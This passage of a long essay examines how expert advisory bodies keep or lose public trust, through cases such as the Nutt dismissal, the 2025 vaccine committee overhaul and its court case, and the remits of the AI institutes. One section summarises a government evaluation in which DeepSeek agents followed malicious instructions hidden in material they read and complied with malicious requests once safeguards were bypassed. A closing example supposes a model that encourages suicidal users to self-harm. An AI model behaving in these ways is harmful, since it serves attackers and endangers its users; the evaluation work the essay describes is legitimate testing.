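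Her compromise seems the best of these options for decisions that directly affect a company's income, as long as the experts give their evidence on the record. For other questions, disclosure and recusal are probably enough. Fineberg's committee proposed that the WHO publish the names and ties of proposed emergency committee members, invite public comments during a probationary period, and explain when it would disqualify someone or make an exception. The discussions could stay confidential, which would preserve most of what the WHO wanted from secrecy. Members could still speak frankly, though companies would know whom to lobby.

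None of these rules would have prevented the trouble over Aduhelm, because they apply to outside advisers, and it was the FDA's own staff who were close to the manufacturer. The FDA's internal review recommended that staff record their dealings with a company, take disagreements to senior managers before the advisers meet, and write a joint briefing paper only when the agency's own experts agree.

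## What happens when governments override or replace their advisers?

The FDA approved Aduhelm although none of its outside advisers had recommended it. Three of them resigned, but the agency didn't remove any. Some governments have gone further. British ministers dismissed the head of their drugs council in 2009, and American officials tried to edit the CDC's scientific reports in 2020. In 2025 the US health secretary replaced an entire vaccine committee and said this would restore public trust. Pollsters were already tracking trust in the CDC, so we can check his prediction against their data.

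### David Nutt and the British drugs council

Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on how harmful each illegal drug is. Drugs are placed in three legal classes, with the heaviest penalties for class A. Ministers must consult the council before moving a drug between classes, but they don't have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in class C, but ministers moved it up to class B in January 2009. The next month the council advised moving ecstasy down from class A to class B, and ministers refused.

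The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, had already told the council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, to apologise for a journal editorial on "equasy", his invented name for an addiction to horse riding. In it he estimated that riding led to serious harm about once in 350 outings, and ecstasy about once in 10,000 uses. That July he gave a lecture at King's College London, published in October as *Estimating Drug Harms*. He repeated an earlier study's ranking of 20 substances by harm, in which alcohol came fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis eleventh and ecstasy eighteenth. He also criticised the government's treatment of the evidence on cannabis.

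Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, asked Nutt to resign on 30 October 2009. Johnson wrote that he could not have public confusion between scientific advice and policy, and told *The Guardian* that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. He had a reasonable case, because a minister answers to voters for the drug laws and may care about things that a ranking of harms leaves out, such as how the police will use a new power. Nutt could say with authority that alcohol did more damage than ecstasy, but he plainly also had a view on whether the law should follow the ranking, which is a political question.

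But Nutt was speaking at a university about the subject his council was set up to study, and the public knew that ministers had made the decision on cannabis. Ministers had also defended that decision partly by pointing to the dangers of stronger strains. When ministers justify a policy with evidence of harm, an expert on harm has good reason to say publicly whether they have described that evidence correctly.

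Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks. In January 2010 Nutt launched a rival body, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, with private money. The dismissal made his ranking far better known than the lecture had. Few people had heard of the council before, so it's hard to say how the affair affected public trust in it.

Scientists responded to the dismissal by drawing up rules for how ministers should treat advisers, and the government published its own version, the *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, in March 2010. An early draft said that ministers and advisers should work towards "a shared position". Scientists objected that advisers who were obliged to agree with ministers would be of little use, and the government dropped the phrase. Under the final text, advisers may publish their research and speak to the media, even when their advice conflicts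 with policy, provided they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. They must respect the government's right to consider more than science when making decisions. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and should publicly explain why when they depart from it.

The *Principles* would have made it harder for Johnson to dismiss Nutt for the lecture, although he could have relied on their rule that neither side should undermine mutual trust. They do much less to constrain appointments, and ministers who can choose the members seldom need to dismiss one. In 2011 Parliament removed the legal requirement for the drugs council to include experts from particular fields, such as medicine and pharmacy. In 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the council after ministers turned down a candidate who had criticised their drug policy on social media.

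### Pressure on the CDC and the FDA in 2020

Most of the pressure on American health agencies in 2020 was private. Career scientists at the CDC write and edit the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, a scientific bulletin that doctors use to follow outbreaks. That summer Michael Caputo, the health department's chief spokesman, and his scientific adviser, Paul Alexander, began demanding changes to it. Alexander complained in an August email that the CDC was writing "hit pieces on the administration". He wanted the agency's director, Robert Redfield, to halt the reports until Alexander could edit them.

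*Politico* revealed the campaign in September, reporting that Caputo's team had held up one study for about a month while questioning its authors' politics. The study examined how doctors were prescribing the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. A House subcommittee run by Democrats later found attempts to alter, delay or rebut more than a dozen reports, and a few of the attempts succeeded. The bulletin's editor, Charlotte Kent, testified that a superior had told her to delete Alexander's email and that she understood the order to have come from Redfield. Redfield said he had told staff to ignore Alexander's comments.

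Hydroxychloroquine was politically sensitive because President Trump had promoted it since March 2020 as a possible "game changer". On 28 March the FDA authorised emergency use of the drug for some hospital patients with COVID-19, which had no proven treatment at the time. An emergency authorisation requires only a reasonable belief that a product may work and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence for hydroxychloroquine was mainly laboratory work and a few small, weak studies. In June a large British trial found that the drug did not save lives. About 27% of the patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who had the usual care. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June.

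Rick Bright, who ran the agency that develops emergency medicines, said the administration had removed him for resisting wider use of the drug. The health department disputed this and pointed out that he had signed the request for the authorisation. Bright replied that he had done so to limit the drug's use to hospitals. Even without pressure, the FDA might well have authorised the drug and then withdrawn the authorisation when the trial results came out. But because the President had been promoting the drug for a week, nobody outside the agency could tell whether pressure had affected the decision.

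Caputo's team changed only a small part of what the CDC published, but a reader who learned of the campaign in September could not tell which part. Politicisation, meaning real or perceived political influence over what an expert body finds or publishes, often damages trust in this way.

### The replacement of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the CDC since 1964 on who should receive which vaccines. Its advice carries unusual weight because federal law requires private insurers to cover, at no charge to the patient, the vaccines it recommends. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr dismissed all 17 members. Brian Murphy, a federal judge, ruled on the changes that followed. According to his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Kennedy began naming replacements two days after the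 dismissals, without the rigorous screening that the department had used for decades.

Kennedy, the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced the decision in a newspaper article headlined "HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines". He argued that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp. He also objected that the Biden administration had appointed every member, which would have prevented the Trump administration from choosing a majority until 2028.

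The complaint about conflicts of interest was roughly 20 years out of date. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Members with ties also had to disclose them and abstain from related votes, which is roughly what Fineberg's committee wanted from the WHO. Kennedy's other argument was stronger, since an elected government can fairly claim some say over its advisers. But committees stagger their members' terms so that no single administration can choose every member.

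The CDC's director decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendations, so an independent director could still have rejected the new members' advice. Susan Monarez took that job at the end of July 2025, and the White House dismissed her on 27 August. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new members' recommendations in advance and dismiss career scientists without cause. Kennedy denied asking for advance approval. He told senators that he had asked her whether she was trustworthy and she had said no, which she disputed. Several senior CDC officials resigned in protest, and Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, became acting director.

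The recommendations changed in stages, beginning shortly before the dismissals.

| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The CDC should stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women | Kennedy, without consulting the old committee |
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines should no longer contain thimerosal, a preservative based on mercury | The new committee |
| September 2025 | COVID-19 vaccination becomes an individual decision instead of routine | The new committee |
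| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns becomes an individual decision if the mother tests negative | The new committee, by 8 votes to 3 |
| January 2026 | The number of routine childhood vaccinations falls from 17 to 11 | O'Neill, without consulting the new committee |

For the last and biggest change, the government bypassed even the committee that Kennedy had chosen. O'Neill acted on the recommendation of the heads of three other federal health bodies. He also cited talks with officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark, and a review of practice in other countries. Murphy noted that the government had not explained why it relied on the heads of those three bodies instead of the committee.

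Some of the new advice was defensible. Britain and Denmark, for example, do not vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B on the day of birth either. Supporters of vaccinating all newborns at birth reply that the United States misses more infected mothers than those countries do, and that the early dose protects their babies. The committee's job was to compare arguments like these, and it had a published procedure for setting out the evidence behind each recommendation. If the government had followed that procedure, doctors who disliked the result could have seen which part of the reasoning they disagreed with.

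### The court case

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), which represents children's doctors, sued along with other medical groups. On 16 March 2026 Judge Murphy ruled that they were likely to win on the two main points. The law requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" for the work they do, and the committee's own charter asks for expertise in vaccines or immunisation. He found that, even on the most generous reading, only six of the 15 members had any meaningful experience with vaccines, and those six included two recent appointees whom he assumed to be qualified. The other nine included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician.

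The government replied that the members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but a good transplant surgeon may know little about vaccine trials. He did not decide whether the new recommendations were medically wrong, and his order is provisional until a full hearing.

Judge Murphy blocked 13 of the appointments, the January schedule and the votes from 2025. The government appealed only over the appointments, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. Its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". They had a point about the consequences, because the committee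 has too few members left to vote on anything, including flu shots. The government says that a court might block any new appointees as well. By the appeal hearing on 6 October, the committee had not met since the ruling, had cancelled two meetings and looked likely to cancel a third. Raymond reported that the appeal court's chief judge, David Barron, was also troubled that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. In late October, Georgetown Law's public tracker of the case, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, still listed no decision.

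The administration has meanwhile given vaccine advice without the committee. In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents to space them out (Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). A federal judge in California has since allowed a coalition of states to pursue a separate challenge to the cuts (Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*).

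Other health committees have stalled too. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, a separate body, had last met in 2024. *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (Roy, 2026) reported that the Preventive Services Task Force, which decides what screening insurers must cover for free, normally meets three times a year but had gone a year without meeting when Kennedy named eight new members in September. Willie Underwood, president of the American Medical Association, called the new slate "a significant departure" from the task force's traditional membership.

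### Rival advice

The AAP had coordinated its vaccine recommendations with the government's for decades, but in August 2025 it published its own schedule, which still recommended COVID-19 vaccines for the youngest children. According to Murphy, Kennedy called the list "corporate-friendly" the same day and warned that recommendations differing from the CDC's were not shielded from liability under the vaccine injury law. Doctors who followed their professional body's schedule had to wonder whether patients could sue them for it.

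Within weeks, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue vaccine advice, and several north-eastern states formed another. Florida instead announced plans to end its school vaccine mandates. The Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota had set up the Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews the evidence much as the old committee's working groups used to. The main association of health insurers promised to keep covering every vaccine on the government's list as of 1 September 2025, but only until the end of 2026.

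These arrangements kept vaccines available to people whose doctors recommended them, but they also meant that the official advice for a healthy baby could depend on the state where the family lived. The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, welcomed the March ruling for bringing some clarity, but said his organisation would be "perfectly happy" to return to its old partnership with the federal government (Fierce Pharma's *Judge pumps brakes on RFK Jr.'s vaccine overhaul*).

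### Whose trust moved?

The people who distrusted the CDC were mostly Republicans, and their trust began to rise before Kennedy replaced the committee. KFF found in April 2025 that the share of Republicans who trusted the agency on vaccines was about ten points higher than in 2023. The committee's old members were still in place, so this rise doesn't support Kennedy's view that replacing them would win back trust. It probably reflected the change of president.

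KFF's figures fell among both Democrats and Republicans after the dismissals. The Republican drop was small and could possibly be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

The results of the Harvard Chan School poll, which asked about the CDC's recommendations, are only slightly more favorable to Kennedy. Trust had stayed at around 75% from 2022 to 2025. Over the following year it collapsed among Democrats, fell by 30 points among independents and barely rose among Republicans. Trust among Republicans could have risen more, since a third of them still did not trust the recommendations.

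Republicans held back even though 65% of them supported a shorter childhood schedule in the same poll. KFF also asked supporters of Make America Healthy Again, the movement most closely associated with Kennedy. Among those who had heard about the new schedule, 28% said it made them trust federal health agencies more, 27% said less, and the rest said it made no difference. Among Democrats who had heard about it, 80% said they trusted the agencies less.

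One explanation is that Kennedy's supporters trust him but not the institution. In mid-2026, KFF found that 64% of Republicans trusted Kennedy for health information, but only 49% trusted the CDC, which he oversees. He had spent years telling his supporters that the agency was corrupt, and appointing new members to one of its committees evidently did not persuade them that it had changed.

People who lost trust could point to how the government had made its decisions. In the Harvard Chan School poll, 68% of adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much, and 60% agreed that agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes. A majority of the public had therefore identified roughly the same fault as Murphy, although such answers also partly express dislike for an administration.

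These polls can't isolate the effect of replacing the committee, because pollsters asked about the CDC as a whole, and in the same period the administration had also cut the agency's staff and dismissed its director. They can still test Kennedy's claim that the overhaul would restore trust, and by the autumn of 2026 none had shown the recovery he promised.

### Can a new committee inherit the old one's reputation?

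The new committee kept the old one's name and legal powers, so insurers still had to cover what it recommended, but it lost some of the old committee's reputation. An Axios/Ipsos poll in early March 2026 found that 60% of Americans trusted the federal government's childhood vaccine recommendations, down from 71% the previous June (CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*). When asked to compare the CDC with the AAP, 35% had more confidence in the AAP and 8% in the CDC.

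Nine months after the dismissals, most people still trusted federal advice and more than half expressed no preference between the two bodies, so the official name still carried some weight. Some of these people had probably never heard of the committee or the change. But those who did have a preference favored the AAP by more than four to one. The AAP had little need to build a reputation because people already trusted its member doctors. In mid-2026, KFF found that 86% of adults trusted their own doctor for health information, including large majorities of both parties.

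This fits O'Neill's account of how people judge experts whose work they cannot check. Hardly any parents can evaluate a hepatitis B trial, but parents can notice that their paediatrician no longer agrees with the government. People trusted the old committee partly because paediatricians agreed with it, and Kennedy could not transfer that trust to the new members. A government that replaced the staff of an AI safety institute would risk a similar loss of trust if outside researchers stopped vouching for the institute's tests, and the institute would have far less than the committee's 60 years of goodwill to draw on.

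Bringing back the old members would not simply reverse the damage. Brian Castrucci, whose foundation co-sponsored the Harvard poll, told Grabenstein that Republican support may fall further once a Democrat is in the White House. A future health secretary could cite Kennedy's precedent to dismiss all of his appointees at once, which would give Republicans the same reason to distrust the committee as Democrats have now.

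## Does going beyond the remit cost experts trust?

When Alan Johnson dismissed David Nutt from the drugs council, he accused Nutt of campaigning against policies that ministers had the right to set. Johnson thought an expert was trying to do a politician's job, the reverse of the complaint made by Kennedy's critics. Experts are commonly warned that people who dislike their politics will start to doubt their science as well. Experiments support this warning when experts back a party or a candidate, but much less when they argue for a policy.

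### Advocates and honest brokers

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke set out four roles for scientists in politics. The choices Britain faced over BSE in 1989 can illustrate them.

- A *pure scientist* studies how the disease spreads and leaves others to use the results.
- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions from ministers, such as whether cattle can be infectious before they look ill.
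- An *issue advocate* argues for one policy, such as slaughtering every herd with a case.
- An *honest broker* sets out several policies, including some that ministers had not thought of, explains the likely consequences of each, and lets ministers choose.

In *Devaluing Science*, Adler (2007) quotes Pielke's definition of the honest broker as someone who tries "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice". Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows people the available trips without telling them where to go.

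Pielke accepts open advocacy as a legitimate choice for a scientist. He mainly criticizes the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as if the science required it. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes this as an attempt to "swim in a sea of politics without getting wet". Scientists at federal agencies should in theory be science arbiters, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* An AI safety institute that reports test results is also acting as an arbiter.

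Critics reply that no advice is free of values. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* argues that all analysis serves some group's interests. It argues instead for the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who admits to taking a side but still tries to help solve the common problem. Even a list of options reflects someone's judgment about which to include. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that values enter even earlier, when scientists decide how much evidence is enough, because that decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The WHO made this kind of choice in its early statement on airborne spread.

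This objection shows that advisers can't keep values out of their work, but they can still say which values they used. If a testing body explains that it would rather raise ten false alarms than miss one real danger, a reader who disagrees can adjust for that when reading its results.

Such openness may make people trust an advisory body somewhat less. *Values in environmental research* reports two experiments in which scientists who acknowledged their values could seem less credible, depending partly on whether the reader shared those values. People may therefore trust a scientist more when she hides her values, even though hiding them makes her less deserving of trust.

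### The eviction ban

In September 2020 the CDC banned landlords across the United States from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. It argued that evicted families often move in with relatives or into shelters, where Covid-19 spreads easily. A narrower ban passed by Congress had expired in July. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that mentions inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and "other measures" to stop diseases spreading between states.

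Congress extended the ban by a month, and the CDC then extended it several times. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left it in place by five votes to four. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority and that only Congress could extend the ban beyond July. On 2 August the White House said that Rochelle Walensky, the CDC's director, and her team had been unable to find legal authority for a new ban. The next day, with Democrats in Congress demanding action, the CDC issued one anyway, for counties where the virus was spreading quickly. The Court ended it on 26 August by six votes to three. The majority wrote that it "strains credulity" to read the old law as giving the CDC so much power.

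The CDC had a serious defence. The words "other measures" are broad, and the three dissenting justices thought they could cover evictions. The Delta variant was also driving up cases at the time. The health researcher Kathryn Leifheit and her colleagues estimated that lifting state eviction bans in 2020 led to about 10,700 extra deaths. States that lifted their bans early may have differed in other ways the study could not fully adjust for, but the CDC had reason to think evictions spread the disease.

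However, the ban made landlords bear much of the cost of protecting everyone else, and epidemiologists have no special authority on whether that was fair. The CDC could have acted as an honest broker by giving Congress its estimate of how many infections a ban would prevent, along with alternatives such as faster rent aid. The reversal in August probably did the most to make the CDC look political, because the CDC issued the ban on 3 August, a day after the White House had said its lawyers could not justify one.

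### The protest letter

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, huge crowds protested across the United States. Nearly 1,300 health professionals and others signed an open letter drafted by infectious disease specialists at the University of Washington. The signatories declined to condemn the protests as a risk for spreading COVID-19, and supported them as vital to public health because racism harms black Americans. They added that they did not take a permissive view of all gatherings, particularly protests against stay-at-home orders.

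Pielke's charge of stealth advocacy doesn't fit the signatories well, because they spoke for themselves rather than for a health agency and were open about their values. They also advised protesters to wear masks and keep their distance, and asked the police not to use tear gas, which makes people cough. Their relative lack of alarm about infection turned out to be reasonable. A study led by the economist Dhaval Dave found no sign that the protests sped up case growth in the cities where they took place, partly because other residents stayed home more.

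But the infection risk in an outdoor crowd does not depend on what the crowd is protesting. Many readers had missed funerals or closed businesses because experts told them to avoid other people. The signatories could have given the same risk estimate for both kinds of protest, then argued separately that opposing racism justified the risk and opposing lockdowns did not. By combining the two judgments, they gave readers a reason to wonder whether earlier advice about gatherings had also depended on politics.

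Pollsters did not isolate how either the eviction ban or the letter affected trust. Experiments can isolate such effects better, although they have to use simpler situations.

### Experiments on endorsements

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested what happened when people learned of this. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned half to read a summary of the endorsement and half to read about the journal's new visual design. He compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

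Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their ratings of the journal fell by 0.85 standard deviations for how well informed it was and by 0.63 for impartiality. Biden supporters' ratings barely rose. The gap between the two groups on whether *Nature* was well informed became about three and a half times as wide.

The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only by about 0.15 standard deviations. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the two candidates.

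A larger set of experiments had similar results. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* (2026), by Syropoulos and colleagues, reports three experiments with 6,281 people, using several journals' statements from the 2020 and 2024 elections. Participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with excerpts from its endorsement. The endorsements lowered trust in science among moderates as well as conservatives. Pielke reports in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that liberals' responses were small and statistically insignificant.

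*Nature* endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024 despite Zhang's results. Stewart-Williams reports in *Should Scientific Organizations Endorse* that the journal's editors had already answered Zhang by writing that "when candidates threaten a retreat from reason, science must speak out". Their position is coherent, since a journal may think it has a duty to speak even if doing so does some damage to its reputation. But the case for speaking is weaker if an endorsement persuades hardly anyone and makes some people less likely to read about vaccines.

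Zhang's study may overstate how much trust real institutions lose by making endorsements. He measured reactions right after people read the message, so the loss of trust may have faded within days. Participants also had to think about an endorsement that many of them would otherwise never have noticed.

### Experiments on policy advocacy

Scientists who argue for a policy seem to risk much less. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans a biography and one Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Some people saw a post that only reported evidence, while others saw one of several kinds of advocacy. Wilson was about as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for limits on emissions from coal power plants, as when he described new findings. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants,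 according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

The researchers did not test a partisan statement, and participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* pointed out that people might also have reacted differently to the same statements from an institution.

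Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at the nuclear result in *Controversy matters*. They showed 2,453 Americans made-up newspaper articles by a Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only gave information, and in others he added a mild or a controversial proposal. Calling for compulsory annual flu shots lowered his credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. But his controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and his controversial climate proposal made almost no difference. People evidently judged him partly by what he proposed, so advocacy in itself did not lower his credibility.

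Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, tested advocacy on a safe subject. In their Dutch experiment, 996 people read a text about replacing garden tiles with plants, and they found the author slightly more credible when he urged readers to do it. Even on this subject, people who worried little about climate change tended to react less favourably to the advocacy than people who worried a lot.

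### Experiments on political posts and protests

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found that 44% of about 98,000 American academics used Twitter to take a side on at least one of five contentious issues, such as abortion or immigration, between 2016 and 2022. Only 7% of ordinary users did. They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones.

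| Political posts | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist |
|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower |

The averages don't show how ratings differed by party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally and rated Republican ones lower, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. The main results were the same in a second sample of 2,000 people.

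Studies of scientists who protest seem to contradict each other. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that joining a climate protest did not reduce an environmental scientist's credibility among 2,856 Americans who read descriptions of protests. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found that participants saw activist scientists as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than other scientists. In the second experiment, with 636 people, reading about a scientist arrested at a protest also reduced trust in the scientist's field.

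The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who only endorsed it, so both had already taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with a scientist who did no activism, which is more useful for someone deciding whether to get involved at all.

### Why do the results differ?

Zhang thinks his results differ from Kotcher's because endorsing a candidate means telling people how to vote, while Kotcher's scientist only argued for policies. This is probably the most important difference between the studies. People who oppose a candidate can take an endorsement as a sign that the speaker is against them, whereas a call to limit emissions is weaker evidence of whose side the scientist is on.

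But the experiments differ in other ways. Zhang studied one of the world's most famous journals, while Kotcher studied one unknown man on Facebook. Zhang also reported results for Trump and Biden supporters separately, because a modest average loss can result from a large loss in one group and none in the other. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers would have to attribute the same partisan and policy statements to both individuals and institutions.

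The loss of trust also depends on what people expected. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought *Nature* very unlikely to endorse a candidate as among those who were sure it had endorsed one. A body that people regard as neutral may therefore lose the most trust when it first takes a side. I worry less about this for an individual researcher than for an institute, because a researcher's post need not commit anyone else.

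None of these experiments tested a government advisory body, and most people may hold such a body to a stricter standard than they would a professor. But in most of the 68 countries Cologna and colleagues surveyed, most people agreed that scientists should be more involved in policymaking.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Pielke worries more about institutions than about individuals, partly because of a story he heard from Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s. The academy never studied the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Press believed politicians would dismiss even a balanced report because, he told Pielke, roughly 60% of the academy's members had signed a petition against the plan.

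Another body, the Office of Technology Assessment, did study it. Congress had created the office in 1972 to advise it on technology, under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office came close to Pielke's ideal of an honest broker. Its reports usually set out policy options with their advantages and drawbacks, without recommending one.

In 1984 the office published a paper on missile defence by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. Pentagon officials demanded that the office withdraw the paper, and it refused. Carter had stayed within the office's remit by assessing whether the technology could work, but his answer was as unwelcome to the plan's supporters as a recommendation to cancel it would have been.

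Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they started with Congress's own staff. The Office of Technology Assessment cost only about $22 million a year, but critics said its reports took too long and that other organisations could do the work. Some conservatives also still resented its studies of missile defence. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save the office, but it closed in September 1995.

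Staying within its remit therefore did not save the office, but it may have helped it last more than 20 years. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the office cultivated neutrality to survive in a divided Congress. That neutrality may also have left it with few passionate defenders, since no party or industry could count on the office's support. Its closure is poor evidence that the public, or even most of Congress, had stopped trusting it, because a trusted body can still lose its budget.

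### From safety to security

The British and American AI institutes both changed their names and remits in 2025. When UK AISI replaced "safety" with "security" in its name that February, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its original 2023 plans had included testing AI's effects on society. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed.

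There is a good case for the narrower remit. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help people build biological weapons, but people disagree about what counts as a biased answer on immigration. A government body that graded chatbots on such answers would soon face accusations of censorship. Its staff also have limited time, and few other organisations can test for weapons risks.

The American change was less obviously a retreat from politics. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In March 2025 *Wired* had reported that NIST told researchers working with the US institute to drop references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Deciding which answers are ideologically biased requires at least as many value judgments as deciding which are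 unfair.

The new British name left some room for research on society. In December 2025, UK AISI researchers and academic colleagues published a study in *Science* on how AI models change people's political views, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute could study persuasion within its remit because it can be a security problem if a hostile state uses it, but unfair hiring software would be much harder to fit in.

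### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 the US centre published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. Most of its security tests were well within the centre's remit. One test examined hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents using the leading American models in the test. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

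The centre also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, as President Trump had asked it to do two months earlier in his AI Action Plan. A government can reasonably want to know this, but the administration had chosen both the country and the kind of bias to look for, and careful testing can't make that choice neutral.

Lutnick then went well beyond the results, saying in the announcement that American AI "dominates" and that the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and short-sighted". Tests of three models from one Chinese company cannot support a conclusion about French or Canadian AI, or even about every Chinese developer. A minister may fairly argue for buying American products, but Lutnick did so while announcing a technical report, which made the tests look like part of a sales campaign.

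The security findings may still have been right. DeepSeek's models were open-weight, so outside researchers could download them and try similar attacks. For a reader abroad who distrusted the Commerce Department, their results would be much better evidence than another assurance from it. Nobody appears to have measured whether Lutnick's message changed trust in the centre, though Zhang's results suggest that people who disliked Lutnick's politics could have discounted the tests too.

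### Should UK AISI help British companies?

Others want to widen UK AISI's remit. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the institute support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that test and check AI systems for customers. They cite a government estimate that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard and help set requirements for companies that want to test AI used in critical services. The UK Accreditation Service, a separate body, could then certify the companies that met them.

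They acknowledge that this would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a political decision. Much of the proposal looks sensible. Inspect is free for anyone to use, and the institute knows more than most government bodies about what a good test requires. Leaving certification to another organisation would also reduce the temptation to favour particular companies.

Helping British companies win contracts is harder to reconcile with the institute's existing work. If the institute found that a test sold by several British firms missed dangerous behaviour, publishing the finding would protect customers but hurt the industry it was supposed to promote. Britain's old agriculture ministry faced a similar conflict between farmers' interests and food safety.

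Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see the institute as a possible honest broker between countries, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. Foreign governments would have less reason to accept it as a broker if it were also promoting British firms. The institute could publish tools and technical requirements that every company can use, and leave export promotion and help with contracts to a business department.

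### When a narrow remit protects and when it silences

A narrow remit protects an expert body when someone else can handle the questions it leaves out. UK AISI can decline to say whether Britain should tax AI companies, because economists and the Treasury can work on that without its help. The CDC could likewise have left the fairness of an eviction ban to Congress, even though Congress might then have done nothing. An elected body's failure to act does not give an agency new expertise or legal powers.

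An expert body that keeps to a narrow remit may stay silent about a harm that nobody else has the access or skill to notice. Suppose UK AISI is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability and finds that the model encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. A health regulator may not get access to the model for months. If the institute says nothing because the problem isn't a security risk, it protects only the developer and perhaps itself.

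The remit should therefore limit what an institute recommends more strictly than what it reports. In the hacking example, its staff could record what they saw, say that they had not studied it systematically, and report it to the developer and the responsible regulator. They could also publish the finding once that would not help anyone misuse the model. They could do all this without deciding whether the government should ban the product.

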